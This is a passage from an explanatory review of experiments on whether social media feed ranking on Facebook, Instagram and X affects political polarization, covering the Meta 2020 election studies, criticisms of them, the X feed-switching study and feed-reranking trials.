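Wagner's reservations are mostly about limits on what the academics could ask and know. Meta let them test a few simple changes, such as a chronological feed, but would not let them invent new features or ranking rules to see whether these reduced polarization. Meta also refused one team's request for data on who follows whom. After *Science* accepted that team's paper, a Meta researcher said they could have used such data after all. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding, but former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully and were unlikely to volunteer more.

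Meta's researchers also recommended finishing the feed experiments first, and they told Wagner that they expected these to be the least likely to show large effects. As a result, the first headlines about the project were favourable to the company. The order also had an innocent reason, because experiments are quicker to analyse and leading journals favour them.

This gives little reason to doubt the published numbers, because the academics chose in advance which outcomes to measure and Meta could not suppress their findings. But Meta helped choose the experiments, and none of them tried to design a less divisive feed.

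### Newest posts first

Critics of engagement ranking often propose a return to the chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, tested this on Facebook and Instagram. They randomly assigned consenting American adults to keep the platform's usual ranked feed or switch to a chronological one for three months around the election. They predicted that the chronological feed would reduce affective polarization and issue polarization (how closely people's policy opinions line up with their party's).

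People with the chronological feed used the platforms much less. On Facebook, participants who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more time each day than the average American user, since the volunteers were already keen users. Those with the chronological feed spent only 37% more, so the change cut time on Facebook by about a fifth (1.37 ÷ 1.73 = 0.79). People also liked, commented and reshared less. Ranking therefore raises engagement, as its designers intend. Some of the lost time went to other ranked feeds. Iyer's primer puts the increase over the whole study at about 2.2 hours on TikTok and 5.6 hours on YouTube.

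The experiments also changed what people saw, as these figures from the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics show. The last column is each percentage change applied to the average share.

| Type of post | Average share of feed | Change under chronological order | Implied new share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political, Facebook | 13.5% | +15.2% | 15.6% |
| From untrustworthy sources, Facebook | 2.6% | +68.8% | 4.4% |
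| Uncivil, Facebook | 3.2% | −43% | 1.8% |
| Political, Instagram | 5.3% | +4.8% | 5.6% |
| From untrustworthy sources, Instagram | 1.3% | +22.1% | 1.6% |
| Uncivil, Instagram | 1.6% | No decrease | – |

These results only partly fit the usual complaint about ranking for engagement. Facebook's ranking exposed people to more incivility than a chronological feed would have, but also to less politics and considerably less content from untrustworthy sources. One likely reason is that the ranking did more than predict engagement. Platforms also demote some posts, such as those from pages that fact-checkers have flagged, and a purely chronological feed removes these demotions. It also favors accounts that post constantly, because nothing filters them. If the demotions affected the results, the experiment has the same limitation as the later YouTube audits, because the ranked feed it tested had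 already been corrected.

The chronological feed also made people's sources somewhat less partisan. On Facebook, the share of posts from like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1%, and the share from sources on the other side from 20.7% to 18.7%. Posts from moderate friends and from pages and groups with mixed audiences made up a larger share.

Afterward, the two groups did not differ significantly on either platform in affective polarization, issue polarization or political knowledge. They also did not differ in whether they voted. Jennifer Pan, who helped lead the study, concluded that a chronological feed is "no silver bullet" for polarization.

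The experiment compared two ways of ordering a feed, so it did not measure the effect of having a feed at all. Both groups still had Facebook, with the same friends, groups, like buttons and arguments in the comments. If using Facebook with either feed had made people 5 points colder toward the other party, the experiment would correctly have found zero difference between the two orderings.

The experiment could also have found no effect because several effects cancelled out. Seeing less incivility might have made people a little warmer toward the other party, while seeing more politics and more falsehoods made them a little colder. The experiment changed all of these at once, along with the time people spent on the platforms, so its result shows only their combined effect.

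### Paying people to log off

Another experiment came closer to comparing a feed with no feed. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024), 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users agreed to deactivate their accounts. The researchers paid a randomly chosen 27% of them $150 to stay off for the six weeks before the election, and paid the rest, the control group, $25 to stay off for one week. The experiment therefore compared five weeks with the platform to five weeks without it. Asking everyone to leave for at least a week made the two groups' experiences more alike, so they were less likely to drop out at different rates or guess what the researchers hoped to find.

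Most of the paid group stayed off the platform as agreed. On a typical day in those five weeks, 15 to 20% of the group used it, compared with nearly 90% of the control group. Because some people logged back in, the researchers scaled up the difference in outcomes between the groups to estimate the effect of not using the platform at all.

Deactivation lowered affective polarization by an estimated 0.031 standard deviations on Facebook and 0.030 on Instagram, but neither estimate met the researchers' test for significance. They could also rule out an effect on issue polarization larger than 0.04 standard deviations in either direction. An earlier experiment, before the 2018 midterm elections, found that leaving Facebook reduced issue polarization by 0.10 standard deviations. Allcott and colleagues suggest that the effect is smaller during a presidential campaign because people hear about politics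 from so many other sources.

The experiment was sensitive enough to detect fairly small effects on other outcomes. Political participation fell by 0.167 standard deviations among people who left Facebook and by 0.090 among those who left Instagram, mainly because they posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions. People who left Facebook also knew less about recent news, by 0.098 standard deviations, although they may have believed slightly fewer false stories. Their mood improved a little.

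Even so, quitting one platform is different from living without social media. The control group spent 43 minutes a day on Facebook, and users who left spent about 10 of those minutes on Instagram and other social apps instead. The people they knew, and the politicians and news outlets they followed, were also still on Facebook.

### What a null result rules out

A null result is an estimate that researchers cannot tell apart from zero. The true effect may still differ from zero, and the confidence interval shows how far from zero it could plausibly be, because effects outside the interval fit the data poorly. If researchers repeated the study 100 times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95 of those intervals would contain the true effect.

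Deactivating Instagram for five weeks changed affective polarization by an estimated −0.030 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.064 to 0.003. The interval includes zero, so this is a null result, but at the usual level of confidence it rules out a decrease of more than 0.064 or an increase of more than 0.003. If the gap between the parties on a feeling thermometer has a standard deviation of 30 points, 0.064 standard deviations is just under 2 points. Deactivation might therefore have lowered a group's average gap from 55 points to about 53, but not to 50.

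Whether 2 points is a lot depends on the comparison. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that affective polarization in the United States has grown by 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. A fall of 0.064 would undo three years of that growth, and even the central estimate of 0.030 would undo almost a year and a half. That would be a large effect for five weeks without one app. Over the 42 years from 1978 to 2020, however, that rate adds up to about 0.88 standard deviations, and 0.064 is only 7% of that. The interval therefore rules out an effect so large that Americans would quickly lose most of their hostility if they logged off, but it still allows one that many people would consider worth having.

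The Facebook result is harder to classify. Its interval runs from −0.062 to just below zero, and its p-value was 0.049. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this far from zero if there were really no effect, and researchers usually call anything below 0.05 significant. But the team tested eight main outcomes on each of two platforms. With 16 independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is about 56% (1 − 0.95¹⁶). The researchers had therefore committed in advance to a stricter measure, the q-value, which takes the number of tests into account. The Facebook result had a q-value of 0.189, above their cutoff of 0.05.

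The experiment did not establish that leaving Facebook reduces affective polarization. But based on these data, a small reduction is a better estimate of the effect than zero, especially since a separate sample of Instagram users produced almost the same result.

People who summarize the project often claim more than its confidence intervals support. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, said that the first papers added to research showing little evidence that key features of its platforms "alone cause harmful affective polarization". *Science* objected to Clegg's interpretation. Wagner told Hendrix that the journal was right to object and that no serious researcher had blamed social media alone. Magdalena Wojcieszak, one of the project's academics, says in the University of Warsaw's *Content exposure on social media* that changes to the platforms' algorithms "do not influence users'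 political opinions and attitudes". Stroud and Tucker were more careful in 2023, saying that changing the algorithm for a few months isn't likely to change people's attitudes and that they did not know why.

### Removing parts of the feed

The remaining experiments took particular kinds of content out of people's feeds, or at least reduced them.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* is the most direct test of "echo chambers", in which people hear mainly from their own side. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) first measured how common echo chambers were. The median American user got 50.4% of their Facebook posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7% from sources on the other side. About one user in five got more than three-quarters of their posts from like-minded sources. Political posts made up only 6.9% of what the median user saw, so most posts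 from like-minded sources were not about politics.

The researchers then ran an experiment with 23,377 users. For half of them, Facebook ranked like-minded sources lower in the feed for three months, as far as it could without leaving some people's feeds almost empty. Participants in this group saw an average of 92 posts a day from like-minded sources, compared with 143 in the control group, and the share of such posts fell from 53.7% to 36.2%. The share from the other side rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%, because many of the replacement posts came from sources with no clear leaning. People also became more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw, which suggests that they wanted them.

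None of eight measures of political attitudes changed significantly. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on all eight, including affective polarization. That limit equals nearly six years of national growth in affective polarization, and it is looser than the one from the deactivation experiment because it has to cover the least precise of the eight results, which concerned votes and views of the candidates. The other seven estimates were all within 0.03 of zero. Nyhan and colleagues also checked 272 effects in subgroups, such as people with extreme views or those who had seen the most like-minded content, and found none significant after correcting for the number of tests. For ethical reasons they only reduced like-minded content, and they warn that increasing it might have a larger effect.

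Guess, Malhotra and Pan led an experiment that removed all reshares, which are posts passed on from another account, from some Facebook users' feeds for three months. Facebook's ranking had once given reshares heavy weight. The participants came from the 193,880 people who had accepted the invitation. In the feeds without reshares, political news fell by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources fell by 30.6%. These users' polarization did not change significantly, but they knew less about the news. Removing reshares also removed useful information because, as Guess explained in the academics' announcement, reshares spread misleading posts but spread even more posts from trustworthy sources.

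The experiment on political advertising was the largest, with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. For six weeks before the election, Meta replaced all political ads in some participants' feeds with other ads. For another group on Facebook, it removed only ads targeted using data the advertiser had supplied, such as a list of supporters. The average Facebook user in the control group saw 23 political ads a week. Removing them had no detectable effect on polarization, and the confidence intervals rule out changes greater than 0.043 standard deviations, or about two years of growth in national polarization.

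This result is less surprising given what the ads were for. Campaigns showed them mostly to their own supporters, and 46% of the presidential ads that Facebook users saw asked for donations, while 26% tried to persuade. Advertisers also pay for ads to appear, whereas the platforms select ordinary posts by predicted engagement. The result is therefore useful evidence about campaigns, but it has little bearing on whether ranking for engagement does harm.

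The project's study of misinformation, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* by Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, came out in July 2026. It reports an experiment that cut exposure to repeat publishers of misinformation by about 70% on both platforms. The cut had no measurable effect on any of the main outcomes, including polarization and belief in false claims. The same was true for people who had seen a lot of this content beforehand, though the estimates for them are less precise.

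The 70% cut in content from untrustworthy sources removed few posts because there was little to remove. In University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, a misinformation researcher who was not part of the project, points out that the nearly 16,000 participants were split in half, and that those in the treated half lost about three of the 250 posts they saw on Facebook each day. Meta had also introduced 63 emergency measures around the election, which had already reduced such content for everyone. Exposure was very uneven. Untrustworthy sources supplied 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw, but about 60% of the political and social posts from pages and groups seen by the most exposed 2.5% of users. An average effect near zero is weak evidence about the effect on that small group, which makes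 up nearly 6 million of the country's 231 million adult Facebook accounts.

These experiments should not be counted as separate confirmations. The researchers randomly assigned one pool of volunteers to a control group or to one of several altered feeds, then reported the results for each feed in different papers. The control groups in the studies of chronological feeds, reshares and like-minded sources have identical figures, including the share of posts from like-minded sources (53.7%), so they appear to be the same people. If that group was by chance slightly less hostile than the pool as a whole, all three comparisons would understate the benefit of changing the feed. The deactivation experiment had its own control group, which makes it the most useful check on the others, but it took place in the same country in the same autumn.

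## Can switching a feed off reveal what it has already done?

The Meta experiments removed the ranking, one kind of post or the whole platform for people who had used Facebook or Instagram for years. Polarization barely changed. This could mean that the feed had never contributed to it, or that a few weeks or months were too short to undo the feed's effect. Critics of the experiments raise the second possibility. They also argue that Facebook's ranking in autumn 2020 was unusually mild, and that changing the feeds of some thousands of people cannot show what ranking does to a society. A later experiment on X addressed part of the problem by switching the ranked feed on for some users as well as off for others.

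### The emergency changes of 2020

Facebook's ranking changed while academics were testing it. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes, emergency measures meant to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues did not mention them in their study of chronological feeds. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues objected that the changes had altered the experiment's control condition, the ordinary ranked feed, partway through.

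Bagchi and colleagues used a separate dataset from Meta to count how often people on Facebook viewed articles from trustworthy and untrustworthy news outlets. The untrustworthy share of views fell by about 24% after election day on November 3 and stayed low until early March 2021. Guess's team ran its experiment from September 24 to December 23, so about seven of its 13 weeks fell within that period. The team had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and Bagchi and colleagues argue that the emergency changes may account for a considerable part of that difference.

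As a rough calculation, suppose that the changes caused the entire 24% drop and were in force throughout the experiment. Without them, untrustworthy sources would have supplied about 3.4% (2.6 ÷ 0.76) of the ranked feed instead of 2.6%. They supplied 4.4% of the chronological feed. Facebook's ranking would still have shown people less of this content, but the gap would have been little more than half as large. The true figure could be higher or lower because the changes did not cover the whole period, the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently, and a surge of false claims after the election may have hidden part of the drop.

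Bagchi and colleagues note that Guess's team had acknowledged that a different alternative to Facebook's usual ranking might have produced different results. They think this caveat is not enough, because the usual ranking itself changed during the experiment, which in their view affects the study's validity. But because users were randomly assigned and both groups were studied over the same weeks, the experiment still correctly describes the difference between a chronological feed and the ranking Facebook used that autumn. The emergency changes mainly limit how far the results apply to other times. That limit is serious, because people cite the study as evidence about engagement ranking in general, and Meta had deliberately made the ranked feed in the experiment calmer.

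Critics also fault the project for not telling readers about the measures. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a response to two of the project's academics, argues that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the measures, and that this raises doubts about the data and transparency. The editors of *Science*, which had published the paper, responded with an editorial, Thorp and Vinson's *Context matters in social media* (2024). According to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, they wanted the paper's conclusions to carry a more prominent caveat than a critical letter would provide.

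The dispute matters more for misinformation than for polarization. Even the project's 70% cut in exposure to repeat publishers of misinformation had no measurable effect on polarization, so a 24% change in similar content would probably not have had a large effect. The deactivation experiment ended before the drop that Bagchi's team measured.

### What years of use leave behind

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who disclosed thousands of the company's internal documents in 2021, raised a different objection when the first results came out. She argued in a Washington Post article, republished by Stars and Stripes, that the chronological feed was tested too late, because by autumn 2020 thousands of users had already joined very large groups whose posts would flood their feeds in any order. If the old ranking had encouraged people to join those groups, it would still affect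 what they saw in the chronological feed.

*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, a 2025 review by Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, gives the general version of this argument. Arvind Narayanan, whose account of ranking appears above, is a co-author. They use the term hysteresis for cases in which a system's present state depends on its history, so that removing a cause does not remove its effect. Suppose researchers test whether the language app Duolingo teaches people languages by asking long-time users to stop for a week. The users will be about as fluent at the end of the week as at the start, but this would not show that the app had taught them nothing.

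A short experiment can even suggest the opposite of the long-term effect. Long-term smokers who quit for two weeks tend to become irritable and gain weight, while the health benefits take much longer to appear. Three months is long for a social media experiment, but many participants had spent a decade or more forming their political views and choosing whom to follow.

Joshua Tucker, one of the project's leaders, accepted much of this. He told the Post that the results cannot show "what the world would have been like" without 10 to 15 years of social media. But they can help a government decide whether to require chronological feeds, because the people in the experiment, like those the rule would affect, already had years of habits, groups and followed accounts. The null result is therefore better evidence about whether switching to chronological feeds would reduce polarization now than about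 whether algorithmic feeds helped cause it.

### Effects that reach both groups

A randomized experiment estimates an effect by subtracting one group's average outcome from the other's, so it misses anything that affects both groups equally. Ranking may have many such effects. Someone with a chronological feed still sees what friends share, for example, and the friends may have found it in a ranked feed. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the problem to testing whether high demand causes blackouts by raising demand at a few randomly chosen substations. The grid compensates if only a few are affected, but if enough are, the whole grid fails, including the substations in the control group. In both cases the experiment finds no difference between the groups.

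Publishers and politicians also respond to ranking. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn what will spread from which messages ranking rewards, and that this gradually changes the supply of posts for everyone. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite an observational study that found a 23% rise in incivility among American politicians on Twitter and attributed it partly to the positive feedback that uncivil tweets received. If Facebook's ranking had a similar influence, a volunteer in 2020 would have seen less civil posts from politicians in either feed, and the experiment would have missed this effect, however large it was.

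This is a good reason not to treat the null results as a verdict on ranking's effect on society. It is much weaker evidence that ranking has done harm, because the argument would apply equally if the missing effects were beneficial or did not exist. To show that they exist and are harmful, Bak-Coleman and colleagues rely on other research, including studies that compare places that got fast internet or social media at different times. They report that these studies fairly consistently link social media to more hate crime, lower trust and greater polarization. But places do not get internet access at random, as the review acknowledges, and such comparisons measure the effect of access as a whole, so they cannot isolate the effect of ranking posts by predicted engagement. *Ranking for engagement*, by Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, isolates that effect in a mathematical model where users' behaviour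 affects what the ranking promotes and the ranking then affects users' behaviour. The model shows how this loop could increase misinformation and polarization, but it does not measure whether it has.

Randomizing whole networks would help, because participants' friends and family would then get the same feed as they do. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no experiment that has done this. Researchers can also study changes that a platform makes for everyone at once. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) examines three such changes, including the "meaningful social interactions" update of 2018. The researchers used earlier trends to forecast how political the feed would have been without each change, then compared the forecast with what happened over the next one to four years. After the 2018 update, the political share of people's feeds shifted immediately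 and by a large amount, and the shift lasted, but the number of political posts they saw barely changed. This method includes the reactions of friends and publishers, but it has no control group, so other events in the same period could distort the estimate. It also measures only what people saw, so it can't show whether their views changed.

Australia may provide a larger test. Its government is moving to make chronological feeds the default, and *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026) suggests this could serve as a trial for other countries. Publishers and politicians would have a reason to adapt to chronological feeds that they didn't have when the change affected only some thousands of American volunteers, though researchers would still need something to compare Australia with.

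Platforms also change faster than researchers can publish. Munger, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, notes that the Instagram experiment came before the app moved to a much more heavily algorithmic feed in 2021, under pressure from TikTok. The results, published in 2023, described a product that no longer existed. Allen and Tucker (2025), in *Platform-independent experiments on social media*, warn more generally that later changes to a platform may invalidate earlier findings.

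### Switching X's feed on

Hysteresis is easier to test than effects on a whole society. Switching a feed off may not reveal its influence after years of exposure, so researchers should also switch it on for people who have not been using it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) did both at once in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*.

X let users choose between two feeds, so the researchers did not need the company's help. The default "For you" tab ranked posts and added some from accounts the user did not follow, while the "Following" tab was chronological. The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov and paid them to use a randomly assigned tab. The experiment ran between July and September 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company but about a year before he endorsed Donald Trump. Participants spent an average of seven weeks with their assigned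 feed, and 4,965 completed the final survey.

Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the ranked feed and 24% used the chronological one, so random assignment created two experiments. Among the roughly 1,200 people who had been using the chronological feed, the researchers measured the effect of switching the algorithm on by comparing those who moved to the ranked feed with those who stayed on the chronological one. Among the roughly 3,760 who had been using the ranked feed, they measured the effect of switching it off by comparing those who moved to the chronological feed with those who stayed on the ranked one.

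Switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. It also made people more conservative. On an index that combined all the questions about policy and current news, those who switched it on were 0.12 standard deviations to the right of those who left it off (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). They gave higher priority to issues that matter to Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were more likely to regard the criminal investigations into Trump as unacceptable, and their views on the war in Ukraine moved closer to the Kremlin's. Using a single index also avoids the problem of running many tests, and the p-value for the index was 0.004.

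Switching the algorithm off for seven weeks had no detectable effect on any of these opinions. The estimate for the combined index was 0.017 standard deviations, in the conservative direction if anything, and its reported p-value implies a confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. If switching off had reversed the effect of seven weeks with the algorithm on, the estimate would have been about −0.12. That is well outside the interval, so a small sample does not explain the null result.

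The raw averages at the end of the experiment show the pattern for four of the outcomes.

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed ranked | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority given to Republican issues (score out of 100) | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Negative toward President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
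| Follows any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

The people who stayed on the chronological feed gave different answers from the other three groups, whose answers were similar to one another. All three of those groups had used the ranked feed before or during the experiment. We would expect this pattern if the ranked feed shifts opinions fairly quickly and the shift lasts.

Neither switch significantly changed affective polarization or partisanship (which party people identify with). Switching the algorithm on changed the combined measure of the two by −0.004 standard deviations, and the p-value implies that the data rule out changes larger than about 0.04 in either direction.

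### Why the effect might last

Gauthier and colleagues think the effect persists because people follow new accounts and then keep following them. A user who switches to the ranked feed might see several posts by a conservative activist and follow him. If she later returns to the chronological feed, she will still see his posts, because that feed shows everyone she follows. Someone who has used the ranked feed for years may have followed many such accounts, and changing the order of the posts does not remove them.

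The researchers checked this with a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of a participant's two feeds, and with lists of the accounts that 2,387 participants followed. Political activists wrote 27.3% of the posts in the ranked feed and 21.5% in the chronological one, while news organizations wrote 11.3% in the ranked feed and 26.7% in the chronological one. People who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, but not liberal ones. If they switched back, they would see a chronological feed whose share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than for people who had never switched, a relative increase of 60%. People who switched the algorithm off did not detectably change which accounts they followed.

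This fits the explanation well, but the evidence is incomplete. No participant switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the researchers did not directly observe anyone's opinions persisting after the ranked feed was gone. The claim rests on comparing users who had kept the default feed with users who had chosen the chronological one. Those who chose the chronological feed were slightly older, more often white and college-educated, and more likely to use X for serious news. Reweighting the groups to match on such characteristics did not remove the difference between the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off. But people who choose their own settings may also differ in ways that no survey recorded, such as a desire for control, and may react differently to the same posts. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

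Many of the chronological users had presumably seen the ranked feed before, since Twitter introduced ranking in 2016 and made it the default. If its effects always lasted, some of these people should have shifted before the experiment began. The older ranking may have promoted different posts, or its effects may have faded. An experiment that switched the ranked feed on, then off, and surveyed people months later could distinguish between these possibilities.

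### How much of the objection survives

The X experiment supports Haugen's general point. If researchers had only switched X's algorithm off, they would have found no effect, even though that sample was three times as large as the one that revealed an effect. They might then have reported that the feed did not influence political opinions. The chronological-feed experiment on Facebook and Instagram only switched the algorithm off, so its null result leaves open whether years of ranking had already changed what users thought.

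The mechanism may also explain part of the difference between Meta's experiments. A chronological feed still shows people the accounts they already follow, whereas deactivation removes those accounts too. Gauthier and colleagues point to the 2018 deactivation result and to a fall in reported net votes for Trump in the 2020 experiment, though the fall did not meet that study's standard for significance. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that one of two earlier Facebook deactivation experiments reduced polarization while the other increased hostility toward outgroups, so leaving a platform does not have the same effect everywhere.

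This evidence still doesn't show that engagement ranking polarizes people. Switching the feed on is the test that avoids the hysteresis objection, and on X it changed people's opinions but not their affective polarization. Seven weeks may be too short to change feelings about the parties, which are more firmly settled than views on a current news story. Researchers have changed affective polarization by reordering posts on X according to how much partisan hostility the posts express, so it can respond to what people see there. But they did this with a feed they had designed, and Gauthier's team tested the one X was running.

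The rightward shift in opinion seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. If so, the shift also increased polarization in one sense, because the parties' supporters ended up slightly further apart on the issues, even though they disliked each other no more than before. This is only a possibility, because the sample was too small to test differences between parties reliably.

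### Where the conservative tilt came from

The shift in opinion counts as a case of Goodhart's law only if ranking for engagement caused it. Some of the evidence fits that explanation. In Gauthier's data, the average post in the ranked feed had 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, regards the political effect as a by-product. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), he says that the algorithm promotes highly engaging political posts, which in this setting happened to be more conservative. On this view, engagement ranking could favour the left in a country where left-wing posts drew more attention.

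A feed could tilt politically without anyone intending it if it promotes posts that draw replies. Petrova (2026), in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*, reports on a *PNAS* study of X's feed and users' values. The study suggests that X promotes posts people disagree with because people reply to argue with them, and that this affects left-leaning users more. Gauthier and colleagues found a compatible pattern in Democrats' feeds, where conservative posts made up 9.3% of political content in the ranked feed and 5.4% in the chronological one.

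The tilt predates Musk's purchase of Twitter, so his ownership cannot be the whole explanation. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) compared users of the ranked feed with nearly two million users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed. In six of the seven countries it covered, ranking amplified mainstream right-wing politicians more than mainstream left-wing ones.

By 2023, though, the owner's activity seems to have mattered. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, analysed ranked and chronological feeds collected from the same American users that February, a few months before Gauthier's experiment. In a politically balanced sample of 376 people, Musk's posts appeared in 94 chronological feeds and 179 ranked ones. Right-leaning accounts reached more people under ranking, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers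 controlled for whether Musk had replied to or reposted an account, how often it posted agitating material and whether it was verified. Left-leaning accounts still lost reach compared with neutral ones. These are correlations, and Musk may have been replying to accounts that were already gaining attention. Still, they suggest that right-leaning accounts gained reach both because the ranking favoured provocation and because Musk gave them disproportionate attention.

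Later evidence is also mixed. Timothy Graham, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, and a colleague found that views of Musk's posts rose by 138% after he endorsed Trump on July 13, 2024, far more than views of other prominent accounts. Graham sees this as part of a wider pattern of algorithmic bias. But the endorsement came on the day of an assassination attempt against Trump, which would have drawn attention to Musk's posts under any ranking. Before the 2025 German election, test accounts that followed comparable politicians from each party were shown more content from the far-right AfD than from any other party in X's default feed. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) lists higher engagement with the AfD's posts as one of several possible reasons.

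If an owner's preferences produced part of the tilt, that part is a case of someone with control over a system getting more of what he wanted, or at least of what he paid attention to, rather than of a proxy going wrong. Gauthier's experiment measured the effect of the whole feed, so it cannot show how much each cause contributed.

Other specialists who commented for Science Media Centre Spain praised the experiment but doubted how widely its result applies. Ramón Salaverría, a professor of journalism at the University of Navarra, warned against extending it to other platforms or to years of use. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, noted that everyone in the sample used X actively and that occasional users, who see less of the feed, may be affected less. Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist at the Complutense University of Madrid, added that X keeps changing its algorithm,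 so the same experiment could give a different result today.

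## Does changing what a feed promotes change hostility between parties?

Swapping a ranked feed for a chronological one changes several things at once. Around the 2024 US election, three research teams made a more specific change to which posts a feed promoted and measured the effect on people's feelings about the other party. None needed a platform's cooperation, because two used browser extensions, which can rearrange a page before the user sees it, and the third worked on Bluesky, a social network that lets anyone build a feed.

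Their results bear on two easily confused claims, that hostile posts make people more hostile and that ranking for engagement does. The second claim requires that engagement ranking shows people more hostile posts than they would otherwise see. Only the Bluesky team compared an engagement feed with a chronological one.

### Moving hostile posts up or down on X

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of the effect of hostile posts. *Science* published a later version in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. The researchers recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer and whose feeds were at least 5% political. Participants knew that their feeds would change, but not whether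 they would see more or fewer toxic posts, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*.

The extension sent each person's "For You" feed to a server, where a large language model checked every political post for eight attitudes, including animosity toward the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. A post that expressed at least four counted as hostile. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw before the researchers changed anything.

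After three days with ordinary feeds, the team ran two week-long experiments, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts down the feed, and the treated group saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that matched the reader's politics, taken from other participants' feeds. The typical person in that treated group received about five extra posts a day, and the group's exposure to hostile posts rose by 23%.

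The day after the experiment ended, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 points warmer on the 100-point feeling thermometer than their control group did (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who had seen more rated it 2.48 points colder (0.17 to 4.79). Each interval nearly reaches zero, so neither result would be very convincing alone. But if hostile posts had no effect, two independent experiments would both produce significant results in the predicted directions only about once in 1,600 tries. Short surveys that the extension placed inside the feed produced similar results, with ratings 3.24 points warmer among people who saw fewer hostile posts and 2.56 points colder among those who saw more.

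People also reported about 5 points less anger on another 100-point scale when the extension hid hostile posts, and about 5 points more when it added them. These changes did not show up in the survey after the experiment, so they were probably short-lived. Almost three-quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

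Surprisingly, hiding 91% of hostile posts had no larger effect than adding 23%. The added posts may have had a stronger influence because they matched the reader's politics. The intervals are also wide enough that one true effect could be several times the other.

Scientific American's *Algorithms really do create political polarization* overstates in its headline what the experiment showed. The researchers themselves chose which posts to hide or add, and the control groups saw X's normal feed. The results could have been the same even if X's ranking had promoted no more hostility than a chronological feed. The experiment shows that an algorithm can change how people feel about the other party, but not how much X's own algorithm had done so.

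Piccardi and colleagues also found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. This suggests that engagement ranking on X might promote hostility mainly by promoting politics in general. In the 2024 version, the researchers found no significant change in how much people used X when their feeds became calmer or more hostile. According to The Decoder's report on the published version, people with calmer feeds spent slightly less time on the platform and gave fewer likes.

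### Five other ways to rank a feed

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that lasted longer than a week and tested more than hiding hostile posts. The five rankers it compared are algorithms that reorder a feed or change what is in it. A panel of judges chose three from a competition between research teams, and the organizers added two that use classifiers built by Google's Jigsaw unit. Jigsaw also paid for part of the study. The experiment ran on desktop versions of Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025, and randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of the rankers or to the platforms' ordinary feeds.

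| Ranker | What it did | Polarization index (SD) | Experience index (SD) | Minutes a day on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts showing compassion, curiosity or reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042 | −0.016 | +0.48 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064 | +0.36 |
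| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51 |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 credible news outlets | −0.044 | −0.068 | +0.19 |

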